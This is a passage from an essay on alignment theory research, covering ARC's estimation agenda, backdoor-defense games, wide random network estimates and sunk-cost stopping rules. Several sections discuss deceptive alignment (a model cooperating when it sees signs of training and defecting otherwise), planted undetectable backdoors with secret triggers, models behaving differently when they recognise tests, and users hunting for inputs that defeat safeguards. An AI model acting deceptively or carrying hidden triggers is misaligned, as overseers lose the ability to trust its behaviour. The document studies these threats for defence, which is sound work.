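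For a particular training algorithm, neither of the last two versions implies the other. Good advice might exist for every network but take too long to find. Or E might find good advice after most training runs, while some unusual networks have no good advice. ARC treats the main statement as the special case in which both T and E have unlimited computing power, so T can pick the worst parameters and E can pick the most helpful advice.

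The time limit also loosens the restriction on compute. If finding the advice takes as long as training the network, the total compute doubles. ARC considers that a small increase for avoiding catastrophe, but it is more than the ELK formulation allowed, and the search could also take ten times as long as training, since the limit is only a constant multiple of training time.

ARC doesn't require the estimator to check whether its advice is true. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can detect this but has no short proof of it to include in the advice, so the estimator has to use the advice without checking it. Making the advice checkable would require letting the estimator run about |θ| times as long. For a network with a trillion parameters, that would be about a trillion times as long as sampling takes, which ARC does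 not expect to be feasible.

The clearest example of advice so far involves two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer is trained. Such a network behaves almost entirely like a polynomial in its inputs, and the polynomial's coefficients fit into a series of arrays. ARC supplies these arrays as advice and believes an algorithm could learn them during training. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from the arrays, and in 2025 ARC had only a partial method for doing this efficiently. ARC's finished results, such as the proof for wide random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), are for problems that need no advice.

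### Whether the advice exists

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) belief in advice comes from mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous mathematical coincidence always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi were threes instead of 10%, we would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns this idea into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input.

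The circuit C takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with the right ending, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, so the expected number of successes is about 1,024. The probability that none succeeds is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, inputs ending in zeros always produce outputs ending in ones.

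The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V such that:

- ∀ C with property P, ∃ π of polynomial length: V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random circuits C, ∀ π: V(C, π) = 0.

Earlier versions had problems similar to those of the matching sampling principle. One version was about circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could recognize these without advice by trying a few random inputs. Many natural kinds of random circuit also nearly always give the same output, so the supposed coincidence was common. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems.

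If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, roughly the claim that if every "yes" answer to some kind of question has a short proof, so does every "no" answer. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher explained that the 99% version is much easier because V can flag any circuit that looks unlike a random one, such as one with an unusual mix of gates, without deciding whether it really has property P.

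One commenter objected that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC replied that the conjecture allows for ordinary coincidences. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. But property P is so improbable that one wouldn't expect even a single circuit to have it by luck. ARC also randomly sampled small circuits with the property, and in each case the circuit made it obvious why the property held. These experiments are only modest support, because it is still an open question whether the same is true of large circuits.

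According to ARC, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans the same way, but points out that a disproof would imply that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which would settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A proof is no more likely, since ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms.

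This makes the conjecture a poor signal for when to stop. ARC says it might change direction if it learned the conjecture was false, and an introductory note to *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for the agenda. But neither a proof nor a disproof is likely to come in time to guide the decision. The conjecture also covers only whether the advice exists, so even if it is true, finding the advice could take longer than training the network.

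### Whether anyone can find it

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks that finding the explanations will be extremely hard, if it is possible at all. When he left, ARC planned to run an explanation-finding algorithm alongside training, with a compute budget equal to some percentage of training's. The algorithm would start with the most important parts of the model's behaviour, but Matolcsi argued that nobody knew how to make it choose the right parts.

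In one of his examples, a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm rewarded for deeper explanations might spend its time deriving Newton's theory, which the model never learned. There is no limit to how long such work could take, so the algorithm might run out of time before it reached any part of the model that involved deception.

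The algorithm can also fail by explaining too little. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about the world that nothing inside the network explains, so the algorithm has to accept this as a brute regularity. But if it also accepts as a brute regularity that the model behaves well whenever people test it, the explanation is useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities the algorithm should accept without explanation.

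ARC replied in 2026 that its plan had changed and no longer lets an algorithm treat facts about a computation as unexplained regularities. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much less likely a chess program is to beat a particular opponent without its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing a sample of games. Only facts about the outside world, such as which word follows "Barack", count as regularities, and the algorithm should learn the simplest set of them from which it can derive the model's behaviour.

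The algorithm produces one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that should help with typical questions about the network, so it also doesn't have to choose which behaviour to explain. The estimator runs for longer when it needs to work out unimportant details. ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to include, but believes that what the model needs to predict its data can guide this choice.

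This is a good answer to the worry about choosing what to explain, but a weaker one to the worry about computation time. The new plan assumes that an algorithm can find a full account of the network in about the time it takes to train it, which was the point in dispute. ARC says that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious. They also make failure easier to recognize, because if ARC cannot explain a network that does a purely computational task, it can no longer attribute the failure to regularities in the data.

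There is little evidence that advice can be found. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression, a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the network. If structure always makes a network compressible, researchers could design an estimator for networks with no structure and apply it to the compressed version of any network that has structure. It is unclear whether an algorithm would have time to find the compression during training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

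Access to a network's internals does not guarantee better estimates. *Low probability estimation* describes experiments by Jacob Hilton's team at ARC on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the internals beat plain sampling, but the best black-box methods did better still.

### When access is the right weakening

A team should consider granting the solver more access when its counterexamples all depend on the solver not knowing something about the particular case, and someone has that information or could easily record it. The team can check whether the missing information is the cause by going back over each counterexample and supposing that the solver has it. If the method still fails, lack of access was not the problem.

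Obfuscated networks fit this pattern. ARC points out that if someone rewrote a network's weights with a program obfuscator, analysing the finished weights could be hopeless in the worst case. Even indistinguishability obfuscation could cause trouble, because the finished code need not reveal which of two equivalent programs it came from, and perhaps only one of them had a structure that makes its average output easy to estimate. Someone who watched the network develop could have recorded that structure before it was obfuscated.

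More access is less promising for obfuscated arguments in debate. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is, even while constructing the argument, so a full record of that process would not contain the flaw's location.

ELK is a mixed case. Advice could supply a description of how the predictor represents the diamond, which the contest strategies lacked. But the most direct advice would be the honest reporter itself. This is another trivial answer, and finding that reporter is the original problem. ARC hopes to use explanations of a network less directly, to flag cases where an output looks good for an unusual reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture.

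Before relying on advice, a developer would also need several things to be true in practice:

- The developer can monitor training from the beginning. Companies often build new systems by further training a model they already have. Matolcsi thought that ARC's plan might then require them to train a new model from scratch.
- The developer can afford a second process that may cost as much as training, or several times as much.
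- Whoever uses the estimate trusts the algorithm that produced the advice and the people who ran it, since the estimator cannot check the advice.
- The developer can describe the inputs that the model will meet. The principle assumes a known random source, and in 2026 ARC had spent very little time on how to handle real data.

An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights meets none of the first three conditions, unless the developer kept a record of training or produced the advice during training, and the auditor is willing to trust that record or advice.

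## Asking for success on average instead of in every case

A team can also keep the requirement and the solver's access the same and ask only for a method that works on average. The team then has to show that counterexamples are rare rather than impossible. Whether this weakening is sound depends on the distribution of situations being averaged over, because a method that rarely fails in randomly chosen situations may always fail when an opponent chooses them.

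### Four kinds of average

Alignment theorists average over four different things:

- An average over inputs lets a method fail on a small share of the inputs that a model receives from a stated distribution.
- An average over trained models lets it fail after some training runs. Training involves random choices, so one recipe can produce many models. ARC's "train and explain" conjecture averages over these choices as well as over contexts.
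- An average over problem instances lets it fail on some problems of a given kind, such as a few of the networks that result from setting every weight at random.
- An average over an attacker's choices keeps the attacker but leaves one of the attacker's moves to chance.

Two methods can have the same average failure rate but very different weaknesses. Suppose training is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 models, and each model may receive any of 1,000 inputs. Method A fails on exactly one input for each model. Method B fails on every input for one of the models and never fails for the others. Both methods fail on 1,000 of the million combinations of model and input.

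| How the model and the input are chosen | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at random | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Model at random, input by an opponent who knows the model | 100% | 0.1% |
| Model by an opponent, input at random | 0.1% | 100% |

The situation in the last row can arise without malice, because a developer who trains all 1,000 models and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep the bad one if whatever makes it fail also raises its score.

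An average-case guarantee still gives a useful bound when the inputs in deployment differ from the stated distribution by a limited amount. If no input is more than R times as likely in deployment as in the stated distribution, the failure rate in deployment is at most R times the stated rate. If a method's stated failure rate is one in a trillion and R is a million, it fails on at most one in a million inputs in deployment. But an opponent who can submit any input may submit a one-in-a-trillion input every time. R is then at least a trillion, and the bound allows a failure rate of 100%.

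The source of the randomness also matters. Quicksort is slow on sorted lists if it always splits a list around the first item. If it picks the item to split around at random, its expected time is on the order of n log n for every list. An attacker who chooses the list gains nothing, as long as they can't predict the random picks. Asking for a good expected time on every list gives up much less than assuming that each list arrives in random order.

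### A game in which chance picks the trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how bad the worst case can be. They used digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key, to plant a backdoor in any model. Someone who can only run the model cannot feasibly find an input on which its output differs from the original model's. For certain models built on random features, they also hid the backdoor from people who have the weights and the training data. The attacker in that construction follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers.

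Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier job. Instead of inspecting a model and declaring it clean, the defender sees one input at the moment of use and has to say whether it is the trigger. This is still hopeless if the attacker has complete freedom, so they left one move to chance:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function f from a known class. The function answers 0 or 1.
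2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, and may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender gets a full description of the function and has to say which pair it is.

The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if

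∃ defender, ∀ D, f: E_{x\*∼D}[min over f\* of P(the defender wins)] ≥ 1 − δ.

Success is averaged only over the trigger here. The attacker still picks the worst distribution and the worst original function, and picks the worst backdoor after seeing the trigger.

A small class of functions shows why the order of moves matters. Each function returns 1 on a single 20-bit input and 0 on all the others, and inputs are drawn uniformly at random. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, it would choose the f that returns 1 on the trigger and an f\* that returns 1 on a different, random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would then almost always see a function with one special input and an unrelated input on which it returns 0, so no defender could do better than guess.

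If the attacker has to choose f first, the trigger will almost certainly be an input where f returns 0. The backdoored function must return 1 on the trigger, so the trigger has to be its special input. The defender can reject any input where the output is 1, which gives a false alarm on about one in a million inputs.

Whether a random trigger is realistic depends on the attack. A bank employee who wants a loan model to approve whichever customer later pays a bribe needs a backdoor that works on an application someone else wrote. The theorems below don't cover an employee who can choose the trigger by putting a code phrase in the application.

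### Which classes a defender can protect

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the answer depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

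The defender wins by treating the suspicious function as a mostly reliable source of answers. The defender collects about 1/(5ε) random examples of its behaviour, few enough that the chance of including an input on which f and f\* differ is at most one in five. From these examples, the defender predicts what an ordinary function in the class would answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. With d = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, the constants in the proof give an error rate of about 1.5%.

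If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can use d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and change only the answer on the trigger. The new pattern is as legitimate as the old one, so the defender learns nothing from the other answers.

The voting strategy takes exponential time in general. A defender limited to polynomial time can use it if the class is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random examples. So every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. The proof uses a class of random functions, which nobody can learn from examples. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted backdoor to insert.

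Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. For uniformly random inputs and trees of polynomial size, the defender only has to run the tree once and reject the input if the leaf is too deep.

Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path in both. Those paths fix at most a + b bits, so at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of inputs follow them, and a + b must be at least 60 to keep the disagreement within ε. A random input reaches depth 30 or more in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, about one in a million. The trigger therefore almost always has to reach a leaf deeper than 30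 in the backdoored tree, where the defender will notice it.

ARC calls this defence mechanistic because it looks at how the function computes its answer. It does not extend easily to other classes of functions. For example, looking for a gate that receives an unlikely combination of inputs does not always reveal a trigger in a logical formula. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight.

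Choosing the trigger at random is not enough to make defense feasible for general programs. Assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against polynomial-size circuits, even when the attacker changes the answer on just one of the 2ⁿ inputs. The code contains enough evidence for a defender with unlimited time to win nearly always, because the VC dimension of such circuits grows only polynomially with n. A defender who also had the secret key from which the attacker built the function could find the trigger easily, so a team that meets this counterexample should consider giving the defender more access before averaging over anything else.

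### How far the game reaches

ARC studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and to stop cooperating when it doesn't. The original function f corresponds to a fully cooperative model, f\* to the deceptive one, and D to the training data.

The random trigger is the weak point of the analogy, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. What triggers a deceptive model's misbehaviour depends on the architecture and the training data, and it may be exactly the kind of input that training never produces. They also think that defences based on learning are unsatisfying, because a similar learning process is assumed to have produced the deceptive model. A mechanistic defence that detected how the model concludes it is in training would be more likely to carry over to deceptive models.

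*Oblivious defense in ML models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at about the same time, studies a defender who can only run the model and tries to recover a good answer instead of detecting the trigger. It constructs efficient defences for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. In another direction, ARC had asked for versions of the game in which the defender knows how the function was built. Its later plan to record a network's structure during training uses the same idea, but to estimate a model's average behaviour rather than to judge a single input.

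### Wide random networks

ARC's clearest success with an average-case goal concerns untrained networks. Wu and colleagues consider a simple network with L hidden layers of n neurons each. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are also random. The task is to estimate a given network's average output from its weights.

That average over inputs is the quantity to estimate, and a worst-case version of the problem would include it too. The researchers weaken the problem by averaging the estimator's squared error over random choices of the weights, so the estimator is allowed to do badly on unusual networks.

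Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The new method instead keeps an approximate description of how each layer's values are distributed and updates it from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. In the first hidden layer, for example, each neuron receives a normally distributed sum. If that sum has mean 0 and variance 2, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√π, or about 0.56. Values in later layers are only roughly normal, so the method also tracks cumulants, numbers that measure how the values vary together and how far they depart from a normal distribution.

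Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error target, a version of this method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial, while the experiments used the more common kind that replaces negative values with zero.

The advantage depends on the network's shape. The researchers conjecture that the squared error is at most about (L/n)^K, where L is the depth, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant they track, so the ratio of depth to width matters most. The table compares their experiments with the two main rounds of the public contest described below.

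| Network | Depth ÷ width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 256 wide | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| 4 layers, 256 wide | 1/64 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 layers, 256 wide | 1/32 | Worse than sampling at K = 4 |
| Contest, Phase 1: 32 layers, 256 wide | 1/8 | The best entries were mostly variants of sampling |
| Contest, Phase 2: 16 layers, 1,024 wide | 1/64 | Submissions due by 17 October 2026 |

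These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

The method does best on rare events, which are what a safety team cares about. In one test, researchers used it to estimate how often an output of networks with four hidden layers would cross a high threshold, with roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which sampling with that budget would nearly always miss, the method's typical error was under 30%. It continued to outperform every alternative tested until the events were almost a hundred times rarer.

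Changing the goal also helped the research. ARC described the basic method in 2022, but says it found the details that make it accurate only after it made beating random sampling its goal. When Wu and colleagues removed two of those details, the error no longer shrank as networks got wider.

### The estimation challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these results. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average value of each neuron within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. The score is the squared error in the last layer, reduced by up to half for programs that use fewer operations than the limit. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms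 to avoid sampling entirely.

In Phase 1, however, the best-performing methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like ARC's compete. By the conjectured formula, this returned the contest to the ratio of depth to width at which ARC's method had already won, although AIcrowd still expects 16 layers to be a challenge. In early October 2026, the announcement still said that the final re-evaluation of the Phase 1 entries, on networks the entrants had not seen, was in progress.

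*A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that a participant wrote with a language model's help, gives some idea of why. One team reported that the gain from ARC's method with K = 3 shrank from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at a depth of 32, where the results were unstable. Another participant found that a simpler calculation of the same kind, using only means and variances, had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Small errors in the estimated averages persist from layer to layer. Several teams found the analytic calculation more useful for improving a sampler than for replacing it, and one used it to roughly halve the variance of its sampling estimates in the middle layers. The survey covers only what people published, and the leading entries, whose errors were around a hundred times smaller than the best published ones, came with no explanation.

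The results so far don't refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithm, not the best one entrants could find in six weeks. But they do show that "works on random networks" is too loose a description, because the same method wins or loses depending on which random networks one averages over.

ARC has also averaged over other kinds of random problem. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) tested the stronger conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by a small margin. Sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/t after t samples, so the sum of these errors over t grows without limit. They looked for an estimator whose squared errors have a finite sum. They found one for the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and another for products of random arrays of numbers.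 For a problem about sequences of linear operations, they found one that works in the worst case, so averaging was not always necessary.

The general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample during a collaboration between the two organizations. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling.

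### From random networks to trained ones

None of this yet applies to the trained networks that people use. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so some cumulants that are negligible in a random network may become important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if researchers could update the estimate after each step of training, they would eventually have an estimate for the trained network. ARC expects updating the estimate to be much harder than the random case, and suspects that it will need the kind of advice discussed in the previous section.

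Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of samples to train a small network, 8 neurons wide, to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the guarantees hold for random networks and the small network stops being random as it learns.

They also leave open whether any method of this kind can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones as the error target shrinks. So the evidence supports an average-case formulation for untrained networks within a certain range of widths and depths. For trained networks, it supports that formulation at most as a starting point.

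### Why the simplex method is fast

Theorists have set aside worst-case analysis before, with good results. The simplex method solves linear programs, such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. It moves from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed programs with n variables on which a standard version of the method visits all 2ⁿ corners, or about 10¹⁵ when n is 50. Yet the method had been fast in practice for decades.

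Averaging over random programs explains little, because real programs don't look random. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise called smoothed analysis. An opponent chooses the worst program x, and chance then adds a little noise to every number in it. The running time T becomes

max over x of E_g[T(x + σg)],

where g is random noise and σ sets its size. They proved that, for one version of the simplex method, this quantity grows only polynomially with the size of the program and with 1/σ. Slow programs exist, but each depends on a delicate arrangement of numbers that slight measurement errors would destroy. Here the average explained practice better than the worst case had.

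### When something selects for the failure

The objection to relying on this precedent is that nobody who runs the simplex method is looking for linear programs that it solves slowly, whereas AI developers may face at least three processes that search for failures.

Training and planning are the most direct. Suppose that one plan in a million for the SmartVault fools the camera and that such plans get the highest scores. If the search procedure considers k random plans, the chance that it finds and chooses one of them is

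1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^k.

This is about 10% for 100,000 plans, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million. A more capable planner searches through more plans, so the same average failure rate becomes more dangerous.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. ARC gives this as a reason for its contest, noting that a highly intelligent system may not fall for artificial temptations. Developers can then see a failure rate close to zero on test inputs and still learn little about how the model will behave in deployment.

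Finally, users search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and once one of them finds such an input, everyone can reuse it.

Noise helps little in these cases. In smoothed analysis, the opponent chooses an input, and random noise is then added to it. A planner that sees the actual state of the vault acts after the noise is added, so it can look for a plan that works despite the noise.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds by trying to make the average failure rate so low that a good deal of selection would still be safe. If one plan in 10¹⁸ failed, about one in 10¹¹ searches through ten million plans would find a failure. This is why ARC wants estimates for events too rare to sample. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes optimizing the model against the estimate, which adds another kind of selection. If the estimator is accurate for most models but badly underestimates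 the danger of a few, optimization may favour those few. Accuracy averaged over models is therefore not enough unless the average covers the models that the optimization produces.

### Which counterexamples point to an average-case goal

An average-case goal is most promising when the counterexamples are fragile and nothing is searching for them. A team can test for fragility by making small random changes to the details of each failure story. Klee and Minty's programs, for example, stop being counterexamples after very small changes. The team then has to ask whether training would reward the failure, and whether the model, a user or an attacker would gain by finding it.

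The human simulator in ELK remains a problem under both checks. It still does well in training when the vault, the camera and the predictor change, as long as it is simpler than honest translation. Averaging over training runs won't help if most runs produce it. Obfuscated arguments in debate also remain a problem, because a dishonest debater constructs them on purpose and wins by doing so.

Asking for success on average is a better fit for the problem of estimating an arbitrary network's behaviour, at least before training. The bad cases include deliberately scrambled networks, which setting the weights at random almost never produces. Once training starts, the team has to reconsider whether the average-case goal is suitable, because training now determines the weights.

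The team must also specify the distribution and explain why the cases that matter will come from it. A distribution chosen because the method does well on it can still be useful for research, as the wider and shallower networks in the estimation challenge may prove to be, but it gives a developer no reason to expect the same performance on a deployed system.

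## Setting the stopping rule in advance, and sunk costs

A team that has chosen a fallback still has to decide when to switch to it. If the team waits to decide until the work has gone badly, the decision will be made by people who proposed the project, spent months on it and told others it was promising. A stopping rule written before the work starts gives them some protection against continuing the project too long.

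### The sunk cost error

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back. People commit the sunk cost error when they continue with something because of what they have already put into it, even though they would do better to stop. The stopping calculation leaves out sunk costs because it compares the value of the next attempt only with the money, time and effort that attempt would take.

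Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested for the sunk cost error at a university theatre. They randomly charged the first 60 people to ask for season tickets $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. Everyone got the same tickets, so the price should not have affected whether they went. In the first half of the season, people who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. In the second half, the groups no longer differed significantly.

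Another of their experiments is closer to the position of a research team. Participants imagined running a company that had spent most of $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a better plane of the same kind. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the rest of the money finishing their own plane. When participants were not told about the earlier spending and were asked only whether to spend the last $1 million of the research budget on such a plane, 10 out of 60 said yes. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because people might expect a nearly finished project to be more likely to work.

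In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to divide research and development money between two parts of a company. Half of them first chose which part would receive $10 million, and the others read that someone else had chosen. All of them then learned how that part had performed and divided another $20 million. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that part $13.07 million on average, compared with $9.43 million when the bad choice was someone else's and $9.18 million when their own choice had done well. The company had already spent the same amount in every case, so the students must have given the extra money because they were responsible for a failure. This is a good reason to have someone who did not start a project help decide whether it should continue.

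Later evidence suggests that the effect is real but often small. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated a different sunk cost experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Participants imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day, and those who imagined paying for it were about 0.3 standard deviations more determined to go. *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2010) found no such effect in a field experiment in Zambia, which sold households a water purifier and gave some of them a surprise discount after they had agreed to buy. Those who paid more were no more likely to use it. None of these experiments involved theorists working on an open problem, so they show that the error is a risk, but not how often it keeps researchers working on a formulation.

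### When past effort is a reason to continue

Philosophers and economists have pointed out that it can be sensible to take the past into account. Thomas Kelly (2004), in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past*, argues that later events can determine whether an earlier sacrifice was in vain, and that it is not irrational to care about this. A team might reasonably want a former colleague's years of work to lead to something. If so, it should openly count this wish as part of a solution's value and ask how much extra work it justifies. It should also consider whether a clear account of why the methods failed would serve the same purpose.

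*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon, 2010) gives three economic reasons why it can be rational to consider sunk costs. Past spending can carry information about how much work remains. Someone who abandons projects easily may get a reputation that puts off future partners. And money already spent leaves less for an alternative, so a team with two months of funding left cannot switch to a fallback that needs ten.

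An example shows how past effort can carry information. Suppose a team thinks its formulation is 40% likely to be solvable. If it is solvable, the solution will take a whole number of months from one to ten, each equally likely.

| Months without success | Probability that the formulation is solvable | Chance of success next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 25% | 5% |
| 9 | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

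For nine months the team becomes less confident that a solution exists, yet each month of work has a better chance of success than the last. The team is therefore right to value the tenth month more than the first, though an outsider might mistake this for the sunk cost fallacy. After the tenth month, the team has no reason to continue. This argument depends on knowing roughly how much work a solution could take. A team with no idea of the total, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, should expect its monthly chance of success to fall for a long time.

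A team can separate these reasons from the effort already spent by asking what the past work has produced and which part of the stopping calculation that changes.

| What past work left behind | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Skill | Each attempt becomes more likely to succeed or takes less effort. The fallback may also benefit |
| Tools | Each attempt costs less |
| Evidence | The probability that the formulation is solvable, and the chance that the next attempt finds the solution |
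| Reputation | The support the team can expect if it continues or switches |
| Money and months already spent | Nothing, except how much remains |

When researchers consider how their skill makes the current problem easier, they tend to forget that it may help just as much with a weaker one. Someone who has spent two years finding counterexamples to ELK proposals would probably be good at finding flaws in proposals for a weaker version too.

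The team can then imagine that another group inherits everything in the table, including the notes, skills and remaining money, without having done the work. If that group would switch to the fallback, the team should too, unless it can name a further reason to continue, such as a promise to a colleague. If it continues without such a reason, it is probably doing so because of the money it has already spent or its own pride.

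### What to write down

A useful stopping rule has six parts, and the team should date it and keep the first version.

1. **The formulation.** The team writes down the situations covered, the requirement, the solver's access and the permitted cost, so that it can later tell a new method from a new problem.
2. **The budget.** This limits people's time as well as money, and sets aside time to write up a failure.
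3. **The review date.** Someone who did not choose the project should take part in the review.
4. **The result that would end the work.** It should include a result that counts as failure, because teams usually find it easier to describe success.
5. **The fallback.** It should be specific enough for the team to start on it the next working day.
6. **The discovery that would reopen the problem.** This lets the team stop without claiming that the problem is impossible.

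Some evidence suggests that setting a target in advance helps. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less money into a failing product if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. But budgets can make people stop too soon. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995), Chip Heath found that people sometimes refused a worthwhile further investment because it would exceed the budget they had in mind. A team should therefore be able to amend its rule, as long as it records the date and the new information that justified the change.

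In a hypothetical project, two researchers give themselves six months to follow up on the ELK contest's lesson that a successful training objective would have to penalize simulating a person about as heavily as honest translation.

| Part | What the team writes on 4 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Formulation | *Situations:* any predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, however its variables relate to human concepts. *Requirement:* no reporter that does best in training gives a plainly false answer about whether the diamond is there. *Access:* the predictor's whole internal computation, but no labels for situations people cannot judge. *Cost:* training the reporter takes at most as much computation as training the predictor. |
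| Budget | Two people for 26 weeks. Each makes up to seven attempts of three weeks, which leaves five weeks for writing up. |
| Review dates | 29 March and 31 May, with a colleague who did not propose the project. |
| Result that ends the work | *Success:* two outside researchers each attack a method for two weeks and find no counterexample. *Failure:* an argument that, for every objective allowed here, some human simulator does as well as an honest reporter. *Midpoint:* all attempts so far failed for the same reason, and nobody has written down an idea to which that reason does not apply. |
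| Fallback | The same problem with more access: the method also receives a record of how the predictor's concepts formed during training. The first task is to check which of the old counterexamples the record would remove. |
| Discovery that reopens it | An argument that simulating a person helped by AI assistants takes about as much computation as honest translation, or a tool that reduces an attempt from three weeks to three days without making it less likely to succeed. |

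This formulation is a subproblem of ELK because it covers only one kind of predictor. Solving it would not solve ELK, but failing to solve it would matter for ELK, which has to cover these predictors too.

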